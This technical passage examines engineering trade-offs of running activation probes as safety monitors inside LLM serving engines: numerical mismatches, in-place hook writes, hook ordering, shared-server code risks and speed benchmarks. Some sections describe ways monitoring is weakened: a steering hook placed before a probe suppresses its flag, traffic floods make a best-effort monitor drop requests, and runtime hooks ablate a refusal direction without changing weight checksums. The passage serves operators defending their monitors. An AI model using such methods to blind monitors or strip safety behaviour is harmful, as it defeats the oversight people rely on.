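After finding a good place for a probe, a developer still has to check that the model behaves as it would without the monitor. Its behavior can differ for several reasons. The monitor's developers may have studied the model in a different program that runs the same weights. Copying an activation can change how the engine rounds it. A hook meant only to read activations may also change them. A tool that accepts other people's code gives them some control over the model, and sometimes over the whole server. Tools with fixed instrumentation points and tools with flexible hooks share most of these risks, which depend more on what a hook's code is allowed to do than on where it can attach.

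### Different programs for the same weights

When a company publishes an open model's weights, other developers write their own code to run them. Hugging Face's library, TransformerLens's older HookedTransformer, Penzai and vLLM each have separate code for Llama. These programs follow the same formulas but don't always produce exactly the same numbers, because a computer rounds after almost every step.

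Many models store their activations in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 256 and rounds, it gets 256 again, and adding a second 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Two correct implementations can therefore give different results just because they add the same numbers in a different order.

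Dumas lists "numerical mismatch with the original models" among the drawbacks of TransformerLens's reimplementations, but doesn't measure how large the mismatch is. NNsight and nnterp avoid it by running Hugging Face's own code. Reimplementing a model can also introduce bugs, which are usually more serious than rounding differences.

TransformerLens's maintainers have largely conceded the point by moving to TransformerBridge, which also runs Hugging Face's code. In a note in GitCode's mirror of the TransformerLens repository, a developer reports that the bridge's logits for M2M100, a translation model from Meta, exactly matched Hugging Face's in a test using 32-bit numbers on a CPU. One should expect an exact match when the same code runs with hook points around it, and the result shows that adding hook points can leave a model's output unchanged.

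#### Folding and centring

By default, HookedTransformer and compatibility mode adjust the model's weights. These adjustments change some of the activations but, in exact arithmetic, do not change the model's predictions.

One adjustment folds the normalisation step into the matrix that follows it. Layer normalisation, the kind GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a vector *n*. It then multiplies each entry of *n* by a learned number from a list *γ* and adds another from a list *β*. The next linear map multiplies the result by a matrix *W* and adds *b*. The whole sequence can be rearranged:

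*W*(*γ* ⊙ *n* + *β*) + *b* = *W′n* + *b′*

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, *W′* is *W* with each column multiplied by the matching entry of *γ*, and *b′* = *Wβ* + *b*. TransformerLens computes *W′* and *b′* once, and the normalisation step then has to output only *n*.

Suppose the vector entering the step is [7, 3]. Its average is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, so *n* is [1, -1]. If *γ* is [2, 0.5], *β* and *b* are zero, and *W* is the single row [3, 4], the original model's normalisation step outputs [2, -0.5], and the linear map gives 6 - 2 = 4. After folding, the step outputs [1, -1], *W′* is [6, 2], and the linear map again gives 6 - 2 = 4. For the same prompt, a probe on the queries, which come after such a linear map, would therefore receive almost the same numbers as before, while a probe on the output of the normalisation step would receive different ones.

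Similarly, TransformerLens can centre what each block writes to the residual stream, and it can centre the logits by subtracting their average. In a vocabulary of two tokens, centring would turn logits of 5 and 3 into 1 and -1. The model would still give the first token a probability of 88%, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. But a monitor that flagged the first token whenever its logit passed 4 would no longer flag it.

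Folding can also change the last digits of the output. The product of two bf16 numbers can need 16 significant binary digits, twice as many as bf16 holds. If the library stores *W′* in bf16, it must round many of the products, and those small errors remain for as long as the model stays loaded.

#### Which program a monitor should match

Hugging Face's code is a natural reference for research on a published model, but the reference for a monitor is whichever program answers users' requests, often vLLM. Schmitt-Ulms warns that taking hidden states from Hugging Face's library and using them with vLLM introduces "a whole class of potential bugs" because of minor mismatches between the two. The warning is about draft models for speculative decoding, but it applies equally to a probe trained in one program and run in the other.

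nnterp's exact agreement with Hugging Face therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with the deployed model. The surest remedy is to capture activations inside the serving engine, as DMI-Lib's developers recommend in DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM*.

None of these sources reports how often a mismatch changes a probe's decision. For a linear probe, small rounding differences should matter only when the score is very close to the threshold. With a threshold of 3, for example, rounding might change a score of 3.01 to 2.99 and reverse the decision. Different normalisation or adjusted weights can cause much larger shifts, so developers should rule those out before checking for rounding differences.

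### Reading an activation can change its rounding

In eager execution, PyTorch writes the result of each operation to memory in the model's storage format, so a hook that only reads the result doesn't change the model's arithmetic.

In compiled execution, a fused kernel often keeps intermediate values in 32-bit form and rounds to bf16 only when it writes its final result. A hook between two fused operations causes an earlier rounding. Yu and colleagues explain that the value a HookPoint copies must be in the GPU's main memory, in the model's storage format, when the hook runs. The engine therefore rounds the value to 16 bits, writes it out, and reads it back to continue the calculation in 32 bits.

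Suppose a fused kernel computes 1.003 and then multiplies it by 3. It gets 3.009 and rounds this to 3.015625, the nearest bf16 number. With a hook between the two steps, the engine first rounds 1.003 to 1, and the product is exactly 3. Both answers are reasonable approximations, though the unhooked one is closer to 3.009 in this case. If the model stored its activations in 32 bits, writing the value out and reading it back would not change it.

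Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM by checking whether the model's output stayed identical, down to the last bit, with a hook in each place. Their results include the following:

| What the hook copies | Output in bf16 | Output in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Different | Identical |
| Values, each head's weighted average and the attention output | Identical | Identical |
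| Attention scores and weights | Not accessible | Not accessible |
| Feed-forward input, neuron activations and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference for queries and keys to disrupted fusion. The order of operations in a Qwen3 layer may explain why hooks on the values have no such effect. According to PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion*, vLLM computes queries, keys and values together and splits them. It then normalises the queries and keys, rotates them to encode each token's position, and computes attention. The normalisation and rotation are small operations that a compiler can usefully fuse, and a hook between them would separate them. The values skip both steps, so a hook on them probably doesn't disrupt any fusion.

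The results are reassuring for most of the places they cover, but they come from one small dense model and one set of compiler options, and other options fuse different operations. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* describes an option for quantised models, which use fewer bits per number to save memory and time. The option converts the attention output to the smaller format as part of computing attention, so the full-precision output is never written to memory and read back. vLLM leaves this option off by default. If an operator turned it on and placed a hook on the full-precision attention output, the hook would need a value that the fusion eliminates, so the "identical" result for attention outputs might not hold.

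Hooks on the residual stream also need testing when a model runs on several GPUs. After each block, the GPUs must add their partial results before the next normalisation step, and vLLM has an option to fuse this addition with the normalisation. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, describes the unfused version as two kernels with a round trip through memory between them. A hook that reads the sum before normalisation may force the engine to use the slower, unfused path or to add the results in a different order.

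#### When small differences matter

A comparison by Fireworks AI gives some idea of the scale. It tested two methods that add the same partial results from several GPUs in different orders. The model still wrote coherent text, and the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two sets of token probabilities was below 0.001. The difference was visible only when the probabilities were compared token by token. A single hook in one layer might cause a smaller or larger difference, and Yu and colleagues' main results don't include its size.

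Even a tiny change can alter a reply when two tokens are almost tied. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 12.0625 are one rounding step from a tie. If the engine always picks the token with the highest logit, one step can change its choice, and every later token then depends on different text. The new reply isn't necessarily worse. Engines already produce such differences when the batch size changes, because kernels may then add numbers in a different order.

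Some uses, such as training on a model's replies, are more sensitive to numerical differences. Hugging Face's *Defeating the Trainer Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* reports experiments in which vLLM generated a model's replies and a separate program trained the model on them. With vLLM computing in bf16 and the trainer in 32 bits, training failed to converge at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It converged when both programs used the same precision, and also with the mismatch at a learning rate ten times higher. A precision mismatch throughout the model is a much larger disturbance than one hook, but a team that collects training data from a monitored engine should still keep the hooks the same throughout.

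An operator who promises customers reproducible outputs would have to record which hooks are enabled, along with the software version, hardware and batch size, because enabling a hook on the queries could change an otherwise repeatable output.

Flexible module hooks can affect rounding more broadly than DMI-Lib's HookPoints. They often require the engine to run in eager mode, as with vLLM Hook's workers that use PyTorch's forward hooks. Eager mode removes the compiler's fusion throughout the model, so rounding can change in every layer, even if the hook reads only one layer and changes no values itself.

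### Writing by accident

A hook can change a model by accident. PyTorch gives a hook the output array itself, not a copy. If the hook returns nothing, PyTorch continues with the same array, including any changes the hook has made to it.

Suppose a developer wants to record the doubled values from the small network on a scale from -1 to 1:

```python
def record_scaled(module, inputs, output):
    output /= output.abs().max()       # changes the array itself
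    saved.append(output.clone())       # returns None
```

The module's output is [2, -4], and the largest absolute value is 4. The hook records [0.5, -1] as intended, but it also overwrites the model's own array with those values. The ReLU turns them into [0.5, 0], and the network outputs 0.5 instead of 2. Writing `scaled = output / output.abs().max()` and saving `scaled` would have created a new array and left the original unchanged. The code for the two versions looks almost the same, and both record identical values.

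A TransformerLens hook function that writes to the activation changes it even if the function returns `None`, although according to the library's guide to its hook system, returning `None` leaves the activation unchanged. The guide's examples switch off an attention head by setting part of the array to zero and then returning the array. Without the `return` line, the head would still be off, because a HookPoint is an ordinary PyTorch module that passes on the array it receives.

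Writing in place can also change more than the hooked step. In the equation *x*_mid = *x* + attention(*X*), the model uses the residual stream twice, once as input to the attention block and once in the sum, and many implementations keep one array for both. Suppose *x* is [7, 3], and a pre-hook on the normalisation step before attention sets the first entry to 0. If the hook returns a new array, [0, 3], only the attention block receives the change, and the sum still starts from [7, 3]. If the hook writes the 0 in place, the sum also starts from [0, 3], so a researcher who meant to test only the attention block would also have erased part of the residual stream.

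PyTorch catches some harmful writes when it computes gradients, the quantities used to train a model, because it checks whether the values it needs have changed. A serving engine doesn't compute gradients, so this check never runs. A developer can prevent harmful writes by cloning the activation and working on the clone, but this takes extra memory. DMI-Lib makes a copy automatically, and any later analysis uses that copy.

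#### Hooks left over from earlier runs

An intentional change can also remain in effect when it is no longer needed if the user forgets to remove the hook. In TransformerLens, `remove_all_hook_fns()` keeps hooks the user has marked as permanent unless the user passes `including_permanent=True`.

Leftover hooks are a particular hazard in notebooks, where researchers run the same code repeatedly without reloading the model. Each time they run a cell that adds a hook, they install another copy. A second copy makes no difference if the hook sets a head to zero, but if it adds a steering vector, the model gets twice the intended amount. A hook left behind after an experiment can also alter the baseline for the next one, so the researcher compares two altered models and may conclude that a new intervention has little effect.

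Johnson objects to hook points partly because users have to keep track of state that belongs to the whole model. This problem occurs whether the places for attaching hooks are designed or flexible, since both TransformerLens and PyTorch's own hooks have it. Giving hooks a clear end point helps. In TransformerLens, `run_with_hooks` keeps them for a single forward pass, while `with model.hooks(...)` keeps them for several runs and removes them when the indented block ends.

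This protection matters more on a long-running server than in a notebook, because the server uses the same loaded model for everyone. If a program adds a hook for one request and fails before removing it, every later request may pass through that hook. DMI-Lib also keeps its hooks on the model between requests, but a leftover HookPoint can only copy data. It may waste memory and time, and in a few places change the rounding, but it can't keep steering replies.

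#### The order of several hooks

Several hooks can share one point, and each may receive what the previous one returned. In TransformerLens, hooks run in the order the user registered them, except that a hook added with `prepend=True` goes to the front.

The order of the hooks matters if any of them changes the activation. If the activation is 2, a hook that doubles it followed by one that adds 1 gives 5, while the reverse order gives 6. In monitoring, a more likely combination is a probe and a steering hook. The example probe from the first section has weights [0, -1] and a threshold of 3, so it flags [2, -4] with a score of 4. Suppose a steering hook at the same place adds [0, 3]. If it runs before the probe, the probe receives [2, -1], and the score of 1 is too low to raise a flag.

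The right order depends on the purpose. An operator who wants to detect harmful requests would usually run the probe before steering, because its developers trained it on activations without steering. To check whether steering has had the desired effect, the operator would run the probe after it. Registration order is easy to change by accident, for example by importing two plug-ins in a different order, so a system that needs both readings should give them separate names and record each explicitly.

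### Other people's code on a shared server

The accidents so far involve people running code on their own model. An accident can do more harm when researchers send code to a server that someone else runs or several people share.

Garcon, Anthropic's internal system, lets researchers run any Python function on the server. Such a function can summarize an activation, but it can also overwrite the model's weights, read or delete files, or copy activations from another user's prompt. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NNsight, consider this design unsafe for a model that many users share. It is easier to accept inside a company whose researchers already have permission to run their own code on the same machines. Garcon's fixed list of probe points doesn't prevent these actions, because it limits where a function attaches but not what the function can do.

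#### From graphs back to code

NDIF, the public service for NNsight, faced a harder problem because outside researchers share one copy of a large model. In the original design, NNsight sent the server an intervention graph instead of a Python function. A server can inspect a graph before running it and reject any operation outside a permitted set. A graph that contains only additions, multiplications and similar tensor operations can change a user's activations but cannot open a file.

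Current releases of NNsight run the user's own Python code, so their format doesn't impose this restriction. That code is harder to check than a graph of tensor operations, because Python offers many indirect ways to reach a forbidden function. A public server that runs it needs other safeguards, such as limiting which Python packages the code can use and isolating the process that runs it. The 2024 paper's argument about restricted graphs is therefore no longer enough to show that a shared NNsight server is safe.

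#### vLLM's insecure serialization setting

A similar trade-off arises inside a company's own serving engine. vLLM runs the model in worker processes, separate from the program the developer controls. To attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, a developer can send the workers a function that receives the model and registers the hooks on it. Anything sent between processes must be serialized, or converted into bytes that the receiving process can convert back.

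vLLM's normal format handles plain data such as numbers, text and tensors. A Python function needs a more powerful format based on pickle, Python's general tool for saving objects, and vLLM refuses to use it for this purpose unless the operator sets

```text
VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION=1
```

"Insecure" refers to how pickle rebuilds objects. A pickled message can include function calls that Python executes while loading it. Anyone who can send a message to a worker can therefore run code there before the worker can check it.

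The setting adds little risk on a researcher's own machine, where one person writes every message, and it doesn't by itself expose the workers to the internet. It is a poor choice for a public service, especially one whose workers run on several machines and communicate over a network that other people can reach. The operator would be weakening a protection on the whole engine to install a few hooks. DMI-Lib and vLLM's extraction feature don't need to receive functions from users.

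#### Changes that leave the weights alone

Hooks also create a gap in checks on a model's integrity. Operators can checksum the weights to confirm that nobody has altered the file. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner for models with weakened safety training. One technique for weakening it, abliteration, finds a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests and removes it from the weights.

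A hook could remove the same direction from the activations while the model runs, leaving the weight file and its checksum unchanged. Messenger doesn't claim that its scanner covers attacks that leave the weights unmodified, and a scan of a clean copy of the model would find nothing wrong. An operator who allows hooks that write therefore has to control and record those hooks as carefully as the weights.

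This also applies to designed interfaces that accept only data. vLLM-Lens protects other users by applying a steering vector only to the request that included it, but a user could still choose a vector that makes the model less likely to refuse. The feature is valuable for research, but an operator should not make it available to the public.

### How much a read-only interface helps

An operator can avoid most of these risks by keeping the monitor outside the model. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes a "cascaded" guardrail, in which a separate moderation model reads the main model's input and output text. The moderation model can't disturb the main model's arithmetic or write to its activations, but the operator has to run a second model and loses the information in the activations. vLLM Hook instead puts the monitor inside the model, and the same plug-in can also steer the model. An operator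 who installs it only for monitoring should make sure that neither the configuration nor incoming requests can turn steering on.

A read-only interface keeps the monitor inside but doesn't let it write. This prevents in-place edits and forgotten interventions, and the order of two readings doesn't matter because neither affects the other. If the interface also accepts only settings chosen at startup, users can't run their own code through it. DMI-Lib comes closest to this among the flexible tools, and vLLM's extraction feature among the designed ones. TransformerLens has a designed list of named points but lets users run any Python function at each one. Restricting monitors to a short list of places therefore improves safety less than restricting the code that runs there.

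Some problems remain even with read-only access. The monitor can still change rounding, as DMI-Lib's hooks on queries and keys do. A probe's developers may have trained it on another implementation. Activations can reveal much about what a user wrote, so the operator has to limit who receives the copies. Read-only access may not be permanent either. DMI's roadmap includes activation steering, so an operator who relies on the current limits would need to check them again after an upgrade.

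Placing the hook where it leaves the output bitwise identical also lets the operator test the monitor by running the same prompts with and without it, keeping the hardware, software and batches the same and always choosing the most likely token. If the unmonitored model gives identical results on repeated runs, any difference in the monitored model's results, even in the last bit of a logit, means something has interfered. If the hook changes rounding, the operator has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a small accidental write could stay within that limit.

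## What each approach costs in speed and memory

A monitor can slow the engine down even if it leaves the model's output unchanged. If its hooks are Python functions, the engine has to leave compiled code and CUDA graphs to run them. If the monitor sends activations to the CPU, the transfer takes time, and the GPU may have to wait. Anything the monitor stores on the GPU leaves less memory for the KV cache, so the engine can serve fewer requests at once. A tool can have one of these overheads without the others, and benchmarks that combine them differently produce figures that seem to conflict.

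### How much data leaves the GPU

The hidden states of four layers of Qwen3-8B for a prompt of 8,192 tokens take up 268 MB. The model has 36 layers, so reading all of them produces

8,192 × 36 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.4 GB

If a probe on the GPU reads the same activations and sends only one 4-byte score per token to the CPU, the total is

8,192 × 4 bytes ≈ 33 KB

Suppose the connection between GPU and CPU carries 50 GB per second:

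| What the monitor sends | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of 36 layers | 2.4 GB | 48 ms |
| Hidden states of 4 layers | 268 MB | 5 ms |
| One score per token | 33 KB | Less than 0.001 ms |

Where the probe runs matters as much as where the hook is attached. When the probe runs on the GPU, the transfer is 33 KB whether the probe reads the residual stream or an unnamed value inside a block.

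The effect is easier to see on a slower connection. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF, the public service for NNsight, with Petals, which spreads a model over computers contributed by its users. Over a network that carried about 60 MB per second, the two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. Petals had to send hidden states to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF made the change on the server and returned only the result. At that network speed, 268 MB would take about 4.5 seconds in each direction.

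### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed activation patching in four libraries on a machine with H100 GPUs. They used one batch of 32 short sentences. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Library | Loading the model (s) | Activation patching (s) |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 |

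TransformerLens took over three times as long as the other three libraries to load the model, probably because it converts the weights to its own format. The patching times were nearly the same, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a library mainly for its features and ease of use. The results for Gemma-7B were similar. On the smaller GPT2-XL, however, TransformerLens took 0.205 seconds and the others took 0.073 or 0.074, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

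Yu and colleagues, who developed DMI-Lib, found much larger differences. They ran 500 real conversations through three models on an H100 and compared running times with those of Hugging Face's library without hooks. With seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time, PyTorch's forward hooks added 34.0–59.8%, and NNsight added 54.1–71.2%. NNsight also ran out of memory on the largest model at the largest batch size.

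The two papers appear to conflict mainly because they use different baselines. The NNsight paper compares hooked models with each other, so its results don't show overhead that all four libraries share. All four attach Python functions and probably ran the model in eager mode. The DMI-Lib paper compares each tool with a model that has no hooks, so its results include the slowdown from giving up faster execution.

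The workloads also differ. Patching needs only a few forward passes over short sentences. Replies in the conversations averaged 400 to 549 tokens, and the model runs a forward pass for each token. These decode steps are short, so a fixed delay at every hook slows them proportionally more than it would slow a longer pass.

The remaining difference is data transfer. A patched activation can stay on the GPU, whereas Yu and colleagues required every tool to move its activations to the CPU's memory. That requirement is reasonable for collecting data, but a probe that runs on the GPU doesn't need the transfer.

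The two papers largely agree about NNsight once these differences are taken into account. In the DMI-Lib tests, PyTorch hooks added an average of 46.9% to running time, and NNsight added 62.3%. A job that takes 100 seconds without hooks would take about 147 seconds with PyTorch hooks and 162 with NNsight, which is about 10% longer. Both papers suggest that the choice of Python-based tool makes little difference, and the DMI-Lib paper also reports that all of these tools are slow compared with running a model without hooks.

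### DMI-Lib's ring buffer

DMI-Lib avoids both Python callbacks and waiting. Its HookPoints, which an engine can record in a CUDA graph, copy activations into a ring buffer. This is a fixed-size block of memory that the program fills from start to end, then refills from the start, overwriting data it has already moved elsewhere.

An activation passes through the system as follows:

1. The GPU copies it into the ring, which is in the GPU's own memory.
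2. The GPU writes a short entry in a second, much smaller ring. The entry gives the activation's position and length and marks it as ready.
3. A thread on the CPU keeps checking the second ring. When enough entries are ready, or enough time has passed, it starts one combined transfer for all of them.
4. Another thread moves the data from a small staging area into the CPU's ordinary memory.
5. DMI-Lib restores each tensor's shape, adds its labels, splits it by request and sends it to a database.

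The model only has to wait for the copy in step 1, which is fast because the data stays on the GPU. The rest happens while the model goes on computing.

This works as long as the connection can keep up on average. Suppose the ring holds *B* bytes, the hooks produce *p* bytes per second and the connection removes *d* bytes per second. If *p* is greater than *d*, the ring is full after

*t* = *B* / (*p* − *d*)

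A 2 GB ring buffer that receives 60 GB per second and drains at 50 GB per second fills in 0.2 seconds. Doubling its size adds another 0.2 seconds. A larger buffer can therefore absorb a burst of long prompts, but it can't make up for a permanent shortage of bandwidth.

### Separating callbacks from waiting

The best evidence about what makes hooks slow comes from a smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues. They removed the ring buffer from DMI-Lib, so its HookPoints fell back to Python callbacks while transfers to the CPU still ran in the background. They also tested Hugging Face's built-in outputs, which barely slow the computation but make the model wait for each transfer, and PyTorch hooks, which use Python callbacks and also make the model wait.

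The model was Qwen3-1.7B. Each test consisted of one prefill step with 64 prompts of 128 tokens, followed by ten decode steps, and the decode figures are for the last of these. The table shows the median overhead in five runs:

| Method | Python callbacks | Model waits for transfers | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | No | No | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| DMI-Lib without the ring buffer | Yes | No | 21.63% | 63.67% |
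| Hugging Face's outputs | No | Yes | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | Yes | Yes | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Waiting for transfers slows prefill more than callbacks do, while the reverse is true for decode. A prefill step processes 64 × 128 = 8,192 tokens and a decode step only 64, so prefill produces 128 times as much data to transfer. Decode consists of many short GPU operations, so it slows down most when the engine has to launch them one by one from Python.

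The experiment also shows how much of DMI-Lib's advantage in decode comes from avoiding callbacks. According to Yu and colleagues, computation accounts for 94.7% of the decode overhead without the ring buffer and 32.9% with it. In percentage points of the model's normal running time, this gives:

| | Computation | Transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ring buffer | 60.3 | 3.4 | 63.67 |
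| With the ring buffer | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.05 |

The transfer overhead is the same in both rows. Nearly all the saving comes from keeping the hook inside the CUDA graph, which does not depend on where in the model the hook sits.

The four methods differ in more than these two respects, so the first table isn't a perfectly controlled comparison. The two overheads also don't simply add up. In decode, callbacks alone add about 64% and waiting alone adds about 11%, but PyTorch hooks add 117%, possibly because a pause in Python leaves the GPU with no other work during a transfer.

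### When there is too much data

The simplest way to avoid overloading the connection is to enable fewer HookPoints before the engine starts. DMI-Lib's two policies handle any remaining overload.

By default, DMI-Lib uses the completeness policy, which keeps every activation the operator requested. Before each forward step, DMI-Lib checks the ring, and if space is short, it empties the ring before the model continues.

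The best-effort policy stops observing some requests so that the model can continue. The operator can choose to drop the newest requests first, which keeps the records of older ones complete, or to protect requests that match a pattern, such as prompts that begin with certain text. If a safety monitor dropped the newest requests first, an attacker might evade it by sending a lot of traffic.

Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded DMI-Lib with a prefill-only workload and all 325 hooks enabled, including hooks on the full tables of attention weights. The overhead was 574.9–725.9%, so a job that normally takes 10 seconds would take 67 to 83. PyTorch hooks had an overhead of 807.0%, so the same job would take 91 seconds. DMI-Lib's advantage is much smaller when the connection is the bottleneck. With a small set of hooks, DMI-Lib's overhead on this workload was 12.9–31.6%.

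In a related test, dropping some requests reduced the overhead from 692.0% to 55.8%, but the job still took more than one and a half times as long as it would have without hooks.

The ring buffer also takes up GPU memory. Yu and colleagues measured how many requests Qwen3-14B could process at once on an 80 GB H100 while a 2 GB ring collected hidden states and logits. The maximum fell from 124 to 116 in compiled execution and from 183 to 180 in eager execution. PyTorch hooks and NNsight used similarly little memory but were slower. Hugging Face's built-in outputs used noticeably more and ran out of memory at a batch size of 64 in the tests with real conversations.

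Storing the data takes extra time. The main tests kept the database in the CPU's memory. A separate test took 384.1 seconds without a database and 402.7 seconds when writing to one on disk.

### Tests with live requests

Yu and colleagues also tested DMI-Lib in vLLM with requests arriving at random times. They compared it with vLLM Hook and with the debug outputs of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine, which let developers inspect internal tensors. Each tool copied the hidden states of every layer to the CPU.

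At one request per second, vLLM Hook increased the median wait for the first token from 12–34 ms to 152–252 ms, depending on the model. Each later token took five to eight times as long as normal. These slowdowns occurred because, as in the previous experiment, each hook made the model wait for a copy and kept vLLM from using CUDA graphs.

TensorRT-LLM with debug outputs took 9.3 ms per token for Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.5 ms for vLLM without hooks. This gap may also reflect a difference in speed between the two engines, not just the effect of the debug outputs. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 ms.

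The result for vLLM Hook is out of date because Yu and colleagues cite version 0, while version 1 builds its capture into the CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues say that capture and steering now have "only a small decoding overhead", but don't give a figure.

IBM, which develops vLLM Hook, compared it with vLLM's own feature for extracting hidden states. When vLLM Hook captured only the last token of each prompt, it had much lower latency than vLLM's feature, and its latency didn't increase with prompt length. This makes sense because, for a prompt of 8,192 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B, the last token's hidden states take up 33 KB, compared with 268 MB for all tokens. When vLLM Hook captured every token, it produced numerically equivalent results without the extra GPU memory that vLLM's feature needs.

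These findings are consistent with the DMI-Lib tests. IBM compared vLLM Hook with another extraction tool, while Yu and colleagues compared it with an engine that extracts nothing, so vLLM Hook could be faster than vLLM's feature and still make the engine several times slower. A probe that needs only the last token would also send far less data over the connection than the DMI-Lib tests did.

### Probes that run on the GPU

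A monitor that needs only a score usually runs its probe on the GPU, which none of the tests described so far did. Spanioli and David ran GateWatch probes this way in vLLM to find out how many could run alongside Gemma-2-9B on a single A100. With 1,000 probes running, the engine kept 97–98% of its normal throughput and at least 99.8% of its KV cache capacity.

At most 48 of the 1,000 probes were real. The others were copies with the same structure and randomly chosen features, which are enough to measure speed but not accuracy. The test also covers only one model on one GPU.

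The comparison with other kinds of probe is useful for separating placement from other costs. In each row of this table, 1,000 probes run at once:

| Kind of probe | What it reads | Throughput | KV cache capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Layer 20, last token | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| GateWatch | 42 layers, all tokens | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Linear, computed layer by layer | 42 layers, all tokens | 95.8% | 99.3% |
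| Linear, computed at the end | 42 layers, all tokens | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Small neural network | 42 layers, all tokens | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 42 layers, all tokens | 66.1% | 72.2% |

The monitors in the last five rows all read the residual stream at the same 42 places, but throughput ranges from 66.1% to 97.1% because they calculate and store different things. The first row is closest to a typical monitor with a probe at one layer. Even with 1,000 linear probes, that setup reduces throughput by less than 2%.

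The two ways of computing the linear probes on all 42 layers give the same scores. A probe that averages activations over the prompt can store a running average of the activations and multiply it by its weights at the end, or it can multiply each token's activation by the weights immediately and keep only a running average of the scores. For example, if the weights are [1, 2] and two tokens have activations [1, 0] and [3, 2], the average activation is [2, 1], which scores 2 + 2 = 4. The tokens' separate scores are 1 and 7, which also average 4. Similarly, a probe that reads several layers can add up each layer's part of the score while the model runs.

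With the first method, the engine keeps a vector of 3,584 numbers for each of the 42 layers, which takes 588 KiB per request (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). With the second, it keeps one number per probe, or 3.9 KiB for 1,000 probes. The second method doesn't work for a small neural network that reads the average activation, because such a network is nonlinear. Holding the 42 residual streams until the end of each forward pass reduced throughput by 7.2% and KV cache capacity by 6.2%, even though no data left the GPU.

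Users notice the slowest replies more than the average ones. Spanioli and David found that, at eight requests per second, GateWatch raised the 99th percentile time per token by 5.5%, neural network probes by 23.7%, and sparse autoencoder probes by 95.5%.

*Language Model Security Modules* reports similar figures for a different system in compiled vLLM. vLLM kept at least 96% of its normal throughput with each type of monitor tested, including probes and a sparse autoencoder, compared with 17–85% with the kinds of integration that other designs require. The overhead is low partly because the system computes only what the operator's rules use, which in one example is 15 of the 163,840 available features.

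### Who ran the tests

Developers ran all these tests on their own tools, and their choice of test can favour a tool even if every measurement is correct. For example, Yu and colleagues required every tool to send complete activations to the CPU, which is what they built DMI-Lib to do quickly. Data transfer would have mattered much less in a comparison of probes that send back only a score.

The closest thing to an outside test of NNsight and TransformerLens is in *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which presents a system for running many monitors and interventions inside vLLM. Changing the activations of a single layer with either older tool more than doubled the average time between tokens, and Blum and colleagues consider both tools too slow for production. But they were promoting a rival system, and David also co-wrote the GateWatch paper.

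Three teams working on separate systems found that hooks add only a few percent overhead when the engine can compile and record them along with the model. Their agreement gives some reason to trust this general pattern. The exact ranking of the tools is less reliable because it depends on their versions and on the workload in each test.

### What free placement adds

Tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that placing hooks freely does not in itself slow a model much. They compared a setting with one hook per layer on the hidden states, plus two for the whole model, with a setting that had seven hooks per layer and about 6.6 times as many in total. The smaller setting is about what a short designed set offers. Average overhead less than doubled in the larger setting, rising from 1.9% to 3.6% for DMI-Lib and from 39.1% to 62.3% for NNsight.

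Most of NNsight's overhead was therefore present with only one hook per layer, in places that almost any designed set would include. DMI-Lib's increase of 1.7 percentage points includes the time spent transferring more data, so the additional places alone probably added even less. Those places were ordinary ones, such as queries and feed-forward activations. A hook that stops the compiler from fusing a long series of operations might add more overhead.

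Designed interfaces can also be slow. Hugging Face's built-in outputs more than doubled prefill time in the small experiment, even though they offer only a few fixed kinds of value. Limiting the kinds of value makes it easier for developers to build a fast path, as vLLM-Lens's developers did for the residual stream, but it doesn't guarantee one.

A hook that can be placed anywhere takes a lot of time or memory when it needs a value that the fast version of the model never stores. Attention weights are the main example, because fused kernels discard them and the full tables are very large. Blum and colleagues reduce both the time and the memory needed with FlashInspect, a modified kernel that saves only the weights above a threshold.

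The kernel can't compute a token's final weight until it has processed all the keys, so it computes a provisional weight by dividing the token's exponential by the running total. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a token attends to two others whose scores have exponentials 1 and 3. After the first, the total is 1 and the provisional weight is 1/1 = 1, so the kernel keeps it. After the second, the total is 4 and the second token's weight is 3/4 = 0.75, so the kernel keeps it too. A final check removes the first, because its weight is now 1/4 = 0.25. The kernel never loses a weight it should keep, because the running total never decreases and so a provisional weight is never lower than the final one.

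The weights for each query add up to 1, so at most ten can pass the final check at a threshold of 0.1. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, this leaves at most 81,920 weights per head instead of 67 million. These could be enough for a monitor that detects strong attention to a particular token, but a monitor that measures how widely attention spreads would lose the small weights it needs.

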